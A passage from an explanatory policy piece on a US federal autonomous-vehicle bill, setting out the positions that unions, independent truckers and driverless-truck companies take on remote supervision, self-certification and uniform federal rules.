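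The work that the two unions' members do explains much of this. Bus operators also deal with passengers, so a legislator can see why someone should be aboard even if software steers, whereas long-haul truckers mostly drive. But the Teamsters also represent bus drivers, including some at the Chicago region's transit agencies, so they would share in whatever the Transport Workers Union gained. They might also organize the licensed remote drivers whom the bill would keep in the United States, though one person may supervise several trucks. The bill leaves the limit on trucks per person to later rules, and labor would have a seat on the committee that recommends those rules.

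Independent truckers are also unhappy. Collin Long of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association objected that manufacturers would certify themselves. "We don't really trust the AV manufacturers," Long told Marquette (2026) in *Highway bill offers big boost to autonomous trucking*. Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026) reports that one driver has asked Congress to keep people in the cab.

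The industry wants one set of rules because a truck that crosses several states must now follow each state's rules. Don Burnette, who runs the driverless truck company Kodiak, praised the bill in CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* for replacing a "patchwork of state regulations". That argument is strong for a truck going from Texas to Chicago but much weaker for a robotaxi that never leaves Cook County, where one state's rules would be enough.
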